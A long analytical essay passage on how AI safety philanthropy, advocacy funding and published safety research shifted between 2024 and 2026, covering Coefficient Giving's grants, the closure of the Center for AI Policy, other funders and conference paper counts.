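That month, Coefficient Giving was also recruiting policy advisers in Washington. Its *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* described plans to "substantially expand" its US policy work and named staff capacity as the main constraint. An adviser focused on grants could expect to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. The suggested goals included more transparency about frontier models, security standards, and tests for national security risks. A Republican administration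 might accept these modest aims, so the political change probably affected the funder's policy goals more than its interest in policy work.

The organisation closed its open call for governance proposals on 25 January 2026. The call had covered technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The closure is the best evidence for a retreat, but Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected governance giving to keep growing in 2026. It wanted its staff to spend more time finding important gaps and less time answering applications.

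The governance team gave the same explanation in May. It now expected powerful AI sooner, and no one had applied to do many of the projects it considered urgent. It had therefore begun to recruit founders and help them start new organisations, such as one that would publish a credible scorecard of AI companies. This work takes far more staff time per dollar granted, so the team had closed the call to make room for it, though it would have preferred to do both.

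The organisation's later decisions support this account. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank IFP, to run public policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced a separate team for US AI policy under him, while Muehlhauser's team kept international policy and other governance work. Each new grantmaker on Watney's team would probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. The organisation would be unlikely to build this team if it had lost interest in American policy, although the planned money may arrive late or not at all.

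The governance team also began to work more on the companies' own policies. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* described this work as a top priority that could help even if powerful AI arrived soon. New laws would make it more useful to improve safety frameworks, since SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require companies to have them. The work could also be read as a substitute for legislation that had failed to pass.

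### The donor's limits on conservative groups

Good Ventures' own preferences make it harder to explain policy grants by forecasts about regulation. Todd reported in December 2024 that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. Republicans were about to control the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so these think tanks were becoming more useful for influencing federal law.

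lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but rejected the claim that it avoided anything even slightly right of centre. He argued that the limits made little practical difference. Other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had searched for years but found only a few proposals good enough to recommend.

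The critic replied that the limits had partly caused the shortage of proposals. People are less likely to found a conservative AI policy group if they expect the field's largest donor to refuse to fund it. Muehlhauser knew more about what his team had turned down, but neither he nor the critic could tell how many groups people might otherwise have tried to start. Good Ventures later became willing to consider more right-of-centre policy grants, case by case. Until then, slow growth in some American policy grants could have reflected the donor's preferences, even if the staff were optimistic about regulation.

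### Why technical grants grew fastest

Ajeya Cotra, who had managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with extensive technical experience to head the grants, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late in the year. A search for a senior hire usually takes months, so this one probably began before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September.

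Planning to triple the budget was a larger commitment than filling a vacancy, however, and its timing is compatible with some political influence. The call for at least $40 million in proposals was open in March 2025, after the veto and Trump's return to office.

In purely arithmetical terms, new staff account for most of the increase in grants. According to Coefficient Giving, the technical team had tripled within a year to six people by November 2025. As the team grew from about two people to six, its grants rose from $46 million to $157 million, or from roughly $23 million per person to $26 million. The team also simplified its approvals for the 2025 call to make grants faster.

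But the organisation chose to hire those people, and that choice also needs explaining. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, better models had made safety experiments more tractable by early 2025, and researchers were held back less by a lack of promising approaches than by a lack of money and qualified colleagues. The letter does not give political setbacks as a reason for the increase, and its account matches what Berger had written a year earlier, before most of the 2025 grants.

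In late 2025 the governance team had 11 people, was still the organisation's largest AI team, and aimed to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This suggests that disappointment with policy did not drive the hiring, because the governance team would then probably have shrunk or stopped recruiting. Disappointment could still have slowed the team's growth.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from October 2024, found $28 million in technical grants so far that year, with about $19 million (68%) of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The share is approximate because the count relied mostly on grant titles. Berger similarly reported that about $25 million, roughly half of the year's technical spending, went to benchmarks of what AI agents can do. American and British officials were using some of these tests, as were OpenAI and Anthropic.

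Tests of dangerous abilities are worth more if rules require companies to use them, like project A in the invented example near the start. By 2026 the largest grants the funder publicised included work closer to project B, with results that companies could use without any new law. The funder gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

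This is the pattern one would expect if the funder had lost faith in regulation, but the evidence is weak. The grants a funder highlights aren't a representative sample of all its grants. The $68 million for Epoch AI, partly for more benchmarks, is more than double what the group had received over the previous four years. Berger's explanation accounts for the shift just as well, since researchers can test alignment techniques more usefully on models capable enough to misbehave.

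Technical grants would probably also have risen if Newsom had signed SB 1047. Models would have improved at about the same pace, and companies would have needed outside auditors from January 2026, giving Open Philanthropy another reason to train people and develop tests. More of the money might have gone to evaluations, but technical spending would hardly have stayed at $46 million. The veto and the backlash may have affected how Open Philanthropy used its scarce management time in early 2025, when it was choosing which teams to expand first, but better research opportunities probably mattered much more.

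### The much larger sums of 2026

In March 2026 Berger warned that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could absorb large grants in 2027 and 2028. Within six months its AI giving was on course to exceed $1 billion for the year, nearly three times the 2025 total. The funder committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

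Coefficient Giving explained the acceleration by saying that its staff now expected AI to have effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's sooner than they had previously thought, perhaps within a few years. They cited rapid progress in AI, agents that write software, and the leading companies' revenue. Berger had changed his views too, admitting in his March letter that people who expected rapid progress had made much better predictions than he had, and that he had kept half expecting a slowdown that never came.

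The other main reason was the possibility of many new donors. If much more money is coming, organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well, so a grant now is worth more than the same grant in two years. The funder therefore encouraged its strongest grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. It also made decisions faster, approving one grant 12 days after the first conversation. That grant was an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

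Pessimism about regulation is a poor explanation for this second increase. Strict rules looked more likely in the summer of 2026 than in early 2025, as employees of AI companies called for a slower pace and members of Congress prepared more ambitious bills. If Open Philanthropy had moved into research mainly because policy looked hopeless, it should then have become less eager to expand that funding. Instead, it committed more money than ever, though it has not published how much of the 2026 total is for technical work.

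Funding outside AI also grew in 2026. Biosecurity grants passed $150 million by about September. In November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced an increase that brought commitments to GiveWell's recommended charities, mostly in global health, to $4.5 billion over three years. He also attributed the increase partly to money expected from Good Ventures and new donors. More money from donors would increase funding for every kind of work, as happened in 2026. It explains 2025 less well, because funding for technical research grew much faster than everything else that year.

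By 2026 the funder was limited more by staff than by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warned that each grantmaker the organisation failed to hire would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter who had sometimes made grants for another funder was puzzled because he could name five established groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. A member of the governance team replied that some groups wanted to find other donors, some extra spending would help but not enough, and staff had no time to keep checking whether every grantee could use more.

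This answer is reasonable, but it means readers can infer little about the funder's policy views from unspent money. A governance project may go without a grant because nobody has had time to investigate it.

The expected donations also depend heavily on the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied a possible $40 billion a year in further funding to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz's existing wealth was also heavily exposed to AI. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One of them said Claude had estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Someone also commented that such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would then be worth much less.

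## Other funders and the choice between policy research and advocacy

Open Philanthropy kept funding policy work after the veto of SB 1047, but it and most of the field's other large donors turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that had lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws since June 2023. CAIP ran out of money and closed in mid-2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, accused the field of severely underfunding advocacy while it paid for research.

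Donors may have stopped funding CAIP because they no longer expected Congress to regulate AI, or because they thought other groups lobbied better. CAIP's closure was an effect of the retreat from regulation only if the first explanation is correct.

### What CAIP wanted

CAIP's model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would have made developers of the most advanced systems hire private auditors. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a model's release if an audit was inadequate. The bill would also have set security rules for the largest data centres, let groups of victims sue after at least $1 billion of damage, and given the government emergency powers if an AI system was escaping human control. CAIP was asking Congress for stricter regulation than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed even though it would have left the decision to release a model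 with its developer.

Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, and the federal government can override state laws. Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause in AI development, because congressional staff responded to that idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. When CAIP proposed mandatory audits, staff invited the group back. In April 2025, three months after Trump took office, CAIP rewrote its bill to suit Republicans, giving more of the work to private auditors and less to government agencies. The sponsors of SB 53 had also adjusted their demands to what politicians might accept, but CAIP gave up much less than they did.

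In under two years CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft legislation, but none of that legislation passed. Green-Lowe wanted the model bill to be familiar to the right people when some disaster made lawmakers want to act, and he did not expect it to succeed quickly. The plan was reasonable, but it made CAIP very hard to evaluate, since most of the benefit would come in a crisis that had not happened.

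CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, roughly 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety research in 2025. Raising money was easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise the money to pay them. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month.

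### Why donors said no

Green-Lowe listed eight organisations and individuals who had declined to help, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some told him they had better options or had heard from others that CAIP was a poor choice, and some said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. That last answer is rare direct evidence that pessimism about politics cost an advocacy group money, but he did not specify how many donors gave it or when they had become pessimistic.

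The refusals that he later published give other reasons. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. It respected CAIP's policy work and found its lobbying record better than expected, but doubted its political skill. It also said that several organisations were now doing great work in AI safety advocacy and that there were not enough donors to fund them all. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, said it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had supported CAIP before, gave much the same answer. By these accounts, CAIP lost to competitors in a growing field. However, a funder might well leave its gloomier views about Congress out of a polite refusal.

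Some of the doubts came before the political setbacks. The Long-Term Future Fund first rejected CAIP in March 2024, six months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of CAIP, left that spring. According to the director, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and did not think CAIP could achieve its mission in the short time left before superintelligent AI. He also preferred research and writing to the daily work of lobbying. A commenter guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left, and the director agreed that this was most of the explanation.

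CAIP's defenders concede that it made mistakes. A former staff member, who still wants far more money for advocacy, wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. The former staff member at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but people who knew the funders argued that CAIP's own failings mattered more. Several other advocacy groups had started without any public sign of money trouble. This is the best evidence against the political explanation, because donors who had given up on Congress should have abandoned those groups too.

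One sceptic warned small donors not to rescue CAIP without knowing why so many informed funders had declined to fund it. Funders rarely publish their criticisms, so the people still willing to give may be the ones who know least. The director replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if anyone had told him whom CAIP had offended or which proposals were unrealistic, but nobody had. The sceptic's rule is sensible for someone with a few hundred dollars to give, but it would have kept money away from CAIP even if the large funders had been wrong.

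Other commenters speculated about the donors' motives. One suspected that funders with investments in AI companies would avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but admitted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP. Another, who works in government relations, pointed to press coverage that tied AI safety groups to their donors and made federal policy work riskier for anyone prominent. The second explanation seems more likely, because Open Philanthropy's letter had mentioned "heightened sensitivities" around lobbying groups.

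### Three researchers for every advocate

CAIP's director set out his wider complaint in a series of seven posts. The fourth, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), argues that researchers had already done enough to justify some basic rules, and that the field now needed people to persuade politicians. He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

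The ratio depends somewhat on whom he counted. He left out CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at the research group Epoch AI. Counting CAIP's staff as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1, and also counting Epoch AI's staff as researchers brings it to 3.4. He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people who do both kinds of work, but a few doubtful cases would not reverse the result.

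He compared the field to a building site. One full-time surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if there are only two workers, the second should build. Policy research gives advocates better proposals, so its value depends on how many advocates can use them.

A simple model makes the claim more precise. Suppose a field's influence on the law is

influence = Aᵃ × Rᵇ

where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and the exponents a and b measure how much each group matters. If everyone costs the same, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b to a. A ratio of 3.6 is therefore right only if 1% more researchers would add about 3.6 times as much influence as 1% more advocates. That is hard to believe about research that lobbyists have to carry to politicians.

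But some governance research reaches its users directly. METR helped companies design their safety frameworks, and the independent experts who drafted Europe's code of practice did not need lobbyists to explain their work. The model leaves out such work, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that the field had too many people writing policy papers for American lawmakers and too few delivering them. In December 2024, CAIP's director met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Their surprise suggests that more research was not their most urgent need.

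He also examined the staff of five large funders and counted the equivalent of 19 people with a research background and 5 with political experience. He suspected that grantmakers favoured applicants like themselves. The political figure depends heavily on how he scored experience, since only one person counted as a full political expert and the rest came from partial credits, such as 15% for someone with a few internships. The figures also included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Even if the counts are right, a funder that had decided to support research for good reasons would naturally hire people who could judge research.

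His practical advice is sounder, because a funder needs someone who can tell good lobbying from bad. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, just after rejecting CAIP, and Longview advertised for a US AI policy specialist in June. This suggests that neither funder had given up on Washington.

He also wanted funders to publish scoring rules so that advocacy groups would know what they had to achieve. One grantmaker objected that groups would game the score, for example by booking hundreds of meetings with junior staff who had no influence. CAIP's 406 meetings illustrate the problem, since the count is weak evidence of whether anyone in Congress changed their mind.

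### Did earlier advocacy backfire?

Advocacy can also do harm, as Open Philanthropy had worried since at least 2020. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that it already had. According to the commenter, advocates took technical, non-partisan proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and its adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral issue. If that is right, what advocates achieved in 2023 contributed to the retreat of 2025.

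CAIP's director partly agreed. He thought it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported, especially since it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. But the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to the subject and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. The commenter replied that nobody had expected Congress to act soon, so an order had appealed to people who thought time was short.

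The backfire theory plausibly explains the tone of Republican opposition, but it isn't needed to explain why Trump revoked Biden's AI order. He cancelled dozens of Biden's other measures on the same day, and would probably have cancelled this one whatever safety advocates had done.

Another commenter thought technical research was more promising than lobbying against an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars, reasoning that companies want safe products and would adopt a good alignment method without a law. The director replied that he did not object to technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research, and the commenter then agreed with him. Many arguments about "research versus advocacy" confuse these two comparisons. The problem he described does not include Open Philanthropy's rapid growth in technical grants, for example.

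### What the other funders did

American tax law gives funders a reason, unrelated to their forecasts, to prefer research to advocacy. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely. Donors cannot deduct gifts to such groups from their taxable income, and a charity that gives too much to them risks its own tax status. A former CAIP employee found that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. With unlisted gifts included, the employee's best guess was 2.5%, or about $20 million of the $800 million the field might spend in a year.

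Those figures are very uncertain. The former employee thought advocacy's share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and total spending anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Advocacy could therefore have received as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million. With a range that wide, advocacy funding could have risen or fallen sharply after Trump's election without the estimate showing it.

The totals for individual funders are a little firmer:

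| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $24 million | $34 million | $20–40 million (planned) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Under $30 million (estimate) | Over $60 million | $350 million (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | None | $250 million (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $30 million (estimate) | $100 million (planned) |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10 million | $20 million (estimate) |
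| Lightcone Commons | – | None | $20 million (estimate) |
| AI Safety Fund | $4 million | $5 million | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure, and the 2026 column gives plans and estimates from mid-2026. The amounts for 2025 add up to about $140 million and those for 2026 to about $770 million, which is still less than Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for $600 million of the 2026 total, and both figures are extrapolations. Longview's comes from doubling the growth it reported for the first half of the year. Some money may be counted twice, since Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026.

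The stated priorities of Tallinn, SFF's main donor, include measures that only governments can impose on everyone: certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches, and committees that could veto dangerous projects. If political expectations governed giving, SFF's grants should therefore show the effect most clearly. SFF gave $42 million in 2023, when hopes for regulation were highest, and $24 million in 2024, but its giving rose again in 2025, when the federal government was backing away from regulation. This pattern gives little support to the idea that SFF's total followed the prospects for American regulation.

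An outside analysis of SFF's 89 recommendations for 2025 attributes about $29 million, or 86% of the total, to AI, but it sorts groups by cause and does not separate researchers from lobbyists. SFF has supported several lobbying groups besides CAIP, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to Green-Lowe, however, SFF announced in 2025 that it would limit its funding for such groups.

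Longview's growth is easier to connect with richer donors than with politics. It mainly finds projects for other people to fund, so the amount it directs depends on how many wealthy people ask for its advice. It more than doubled its AI giving in 2025, the same year it told CAIP that policy groups already had more good projects than its donors could fund. Longview does not list most of its grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new money went to policy.

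The Future of Life Institute does not fit into the table because the available figure, about $39 million in grants, covers many years. It has its own lobbying arm and received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It had rarely funded other organisations' lobbying, but by 2025 it had made a fairly large grant to Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53. This is a single grant, but Encode had just lost its biggest campaign, so the veto of SB 1047 clearly did not deter the institute.

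The remaining funders mostly support work that does not depend on new laws. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for academic research. Its $10 million for 2025 went to 27 projects on the science of AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up in 2023, has an AI Safety Fund that paid for tests of biological, cyber and agent risks in two rounds, in November 2024 and December 2025. The second round was slightly larger, even though Trump had cancelled Biden's order in between. The companies also wanted these tests for their own safety frameworks, which probably explains why they kept paying.

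The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, began giving in this area only in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so counting all of it as AI safety would overstate the foundation's funding for the field. The foundation's money comes from OpenAI's success, so it seems unlikely to fund groups trying to restrict developers.

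### Governance grants before 2024

The hand-built dataset of the field's grants and events contains the most striking figures on governance funding:

| Year | Recorded governance grants |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million |

Governance grants grew 46-fold in five years. They had already almost tripled in 2022, before the political excitement of 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. They grew by a further 79% in 2023. Hopes of regulation may have contributed to that last increase, but the field was moving into governance before governments showed much interest.

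The series is also incomplete because it omits the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave over five years, starting in 2019, to found the think tank CSET, which the dataset records separately. That is $11 million a year, over seven times the series' total for governance grants in 2020. Including it would make the rise much less dramatic.

The series does not distinguish research from advocacy, and it ends before the veto and Trump's election, so it cannot show whether donors pulled back after either. For 2024 to mid-2026, the dataset instead counts events, and 26 of the 82 that did not involve money concerned governance. These include summits and new laws, so the count can rise when governments are more active even if the AI safety field is not. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones.

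### From lobbying to elections

The fights over state laws brought in far larger sums than CAIP had ever sought. In August 2025, weeks after the Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI rules, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can raise unlimited money to influence elections but cannot give it to candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

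In response, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First, a network to help candidates from both parties who favoured AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy organisation, Public First Action. The gift would have paid for CAIP for more than twelve years, and it equals the best guess for what the whole AI safety field had been spending on direct advocacy each year.

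The state laws probably prompted much of the industry's spending, given the choice of Bores as a target, and that spending gave the industry's opponents a reason to raise money. The midterm elections and the companies' growing wealth would have brought some AI money into politics in 2026 anyway. Anthropic also had commercial interests in the rules Congress might write, so its gift is not comparable to a grant from a safety foundation. The opening commitments on the industry's side were several times larger than those of its opponents.

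Individual donors became interested in elections too. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described many posts on the forum LessWrong about the benefits of political giving. It corrected its account of their tax advice after a reader pointed out that donors cannot deduct campaign gifts. CAIP had done a little election work in 2024, when it endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI companies about their voluntary security promises, in language similar to that of CAIP's questionnaire.

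Political defeat therefore seems to have changed advocacy more than reduced it. The Secure AI Project took up state legislation, co-sponsoring SB 53 and working closely with the sponsors of the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation built the largest team in Washington, with support from Open Philanthropy. Other groups looked for issues that a Republican government might like, such as the security of advanced chips. According to CAIP's former employee, for a time no one was left drafting and promoting a law strong enough to reduce the risk substantially.

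Larger demands returned in 2026. In November, for example, Anthropic's chief executive used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask Congress for compulsory audits and a government power to block risky training. CAIP, which had published the first version of its own bill in April 2024, had by then been closed for well over a year. Its former employee had kept a package of its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start again.

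## What published research shows about priorities

Companies and funders choose how to describe their own priorities, but outsiders can count published papers. These counts are most useful for technical safety research, because lobbyists rarely write papers for scientific conferences and companies send much of their compliance work to regulators.

### Safety's share of conference papers

The most up-to-date count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as being about the safety of advanced AI, a neighbouring subject such as fairness, or AI in general. It classified 2,328 papers as safety papers. Their share of all accepted papers rose slowly from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to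 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Training models to behave as intended came next with 457, followed by resistance to adversarial inputs (298) and red-teaming (286). Resistance to adversarial inputs led in the early years, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were almost no papers at first on tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, or scheming and deception, but their numbers grew. Only 26 papers were about policy and governance.

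Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the field's own institutions. The study searched each paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the leading AI companies. It found links in 5 of 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve, or about 16%. It probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure by less than two percentage points. Even if every specialist funder had adjusted its grants in response to news from Washington, those grants could directly explain only a small part of the rise. The funders may have had more influence indirectly, by starting topics that other researchers took up.

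The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, and treats trivial and important papers alike. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which covers a separate database of nearly 4,000 papers, describes most of them as not substantive and says that academics mainly write such papers to win citations and jobs. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests another reason for the growth, that safety became a good subject for an academic career.

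### Other counts, other definitions

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) reached a similar total from 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. But the two studies differ on topics. In Silva's data, interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers, while robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Silva puts robustness research on ordinary models in a separate category, which could explain why interpretability dominates the early years. Each study also has only a few dozen safety papers from 2020, so a handful could change the early percentages a lot.

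Growth looks much slower in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used keywords to find security and safety papers at six conferences. It found 276 in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. That count rose by a factor of 2.3, while the three-conference count rose more than sevenfold, from 101 to 744. Keywords also catch older kinds of security research, such as work on fooling image classifiers. A count built around the most advanced models starts much lower and grows whenever a security researcher switches from image classifiers to chatbots.

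Some of the growth therefore probably comes from existing researchers changing their subject. Stanford HAI's figures support this, because responsible AI of all kinds, including fairness and privacy, has accounted for around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019.

AI safety research was already a large field if defined broadly. *How we define AI safety*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, includes any research on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few side effects. Under this definition, ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, five times the total that the three-conference study found for all countries over eight years.

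### When the projects began

A paper appears months after its authors chose the subject. ICLR's submission deadline falls around the end of September in the year before the conference, ICML's around the end of January and NeurIPS's in May. The table is based on an assumed six months from the start of a project to submission. Many projects take less time, but authors resubmit rejected papers to later conferences, which adds to the delay.

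| Conference year | Safety's share | Likely start of projects | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5% | March to November 2022 | ChatGPT not yet released |
| 2024 | 4.2% | March to November 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 available; Biden's order only near the end |
| 2025 | 6.1% | April to November 2024 | SB 1047 debated and vetoed; Trump elected near the end |
| 2026 | 8.3% | March to July 2025 | Biden's order revoked; EU code published near the end |

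The share almost tripled between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. Biden signed his executive order a month after the submission deadline for ICLR 2024, too late for it to have been the main cause. ChatGPT's release is a much better explanation, because it gave researchers both a reason to worry about language models and an easy way to experiment on one.

But ChatGPT also led governments to start writing rules, and some researchers may have chosen safety in 2023 because they expected regulation. The rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since AI progress and expected regulation increased together.

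After Trump's election, American regulation became less likely while models kept improving. If the prospect of regulation had been driving safety research, people should have started fewer safety projects in 2025, and the share of papers about safety should have stalled or fallen at the 2026 conferences. If better models were driving it, the share should have kept rising. It rose by 2.3 percentage points, slightly more than the year before. The 2026 figure is probably too low, because the share has been growing and the figure leaves out NeurIPS, which has the latest deadline.

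The 2025 conferences are much less useful for this test. The submission deadline for ICML 2025 came ten days after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the deadline for NeurIPS came less than four months after. The growth in 2025 came mostly from projects that began before the American retreat, so it does not prove that researchers ignored the retreat.

An effect could still appear later. If projects typically take a year, researchers began the 2026 papers between September 2024 and January 2025, when the retreat had barely started. A doctoral student who chose a safety topic in 2023 may also keep publishing on it until 2027, regardless of US policy. Grants take even longer to affect the count, because a new group has to hire people before it can write papers. Open Philanthropy's larger technical grants of 2025 should therefore affect the count mainly from 2026 onwards.

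### Did research follow the law from country to country?

The continued rise is evidence against American regulation as the main cause, but European rules were also getting stricter during those months. If those rules were responsible, Europe should have done better than places without them.

ETO's figures, which end in 2024, give this idea little support. The number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139% in Germany, 109% in France and 176% in Italy. But it also grew by 119% in Britain, which is outside the EU, by 365% in China and by 1,481% in India. These differences probably owe more to how fast each country's AI research was growing overall than to regulation.

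Stanford HAI's figures fit the European explanation even less well. Europe's output of responsible-AI papers at the selected conferences fell in 2024 and again in 2025, as the AI Act was coming into force. The American total halved from 788 to 394 between 2024 and 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Trump's return to office is unlikely to explain the American fall, because most of the projects behind the 2025 papers began before it. The reversal is abrupt enough that a change in how the compilers assigned papers to countries may explain part of it. All these figures cover fairness and privacy as well as safety.

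Governments also produce some of the research. In *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute said it planned to present ten papers at the conference. Even if all ten were main-conference papers on safety, they would make up only about 1.3% of the 744 safety papers the three conferences accepted that year.

Businesses report more influence from the law than the paper counts suggest. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 43% of organisations named the EU AI Act as an influence on their responsible-AI decisions in 2025. A US presidential order on AI was named by 21%, up from 19% the year before. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so some respondents may have meant Trump's own order. The survey asked how organisations manage AI and did not ask researchers why they chose their topics.

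### What the leading companies publish

Conference papers mostly show what academics are doing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of leading companies' output that concerns safety, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each one from its title alone. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which surprised the study's author.

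The fall may not be real. A commenter pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, and posted a list of 15 examples compiled by Claude. In a hypothetical case, if a company put 40 posts on its main site in a year and 16 were about safety, the safety share would be 40%. Adding 15 safety posts from a second blog would raise the share to 31 out of 55, or 56%. If the company gradually moved its safety posts to the second blog, the safety share on the main site would fall even if the research had not changed.

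Another commenter argued that public data can't answer the question because the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. This makes the share of safety work look too high at every company, and a company can raise its share by publishing less of its other research. Google DeepMind, however, also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its share. OpenAI's apparent improvement deserves particular caution because the company disbanded its Superalignment team in the same period.

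The companies seem to have become more secretive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. It lists competition and Google DeepMind's shift towards products as likely reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences had also declined by 2024.

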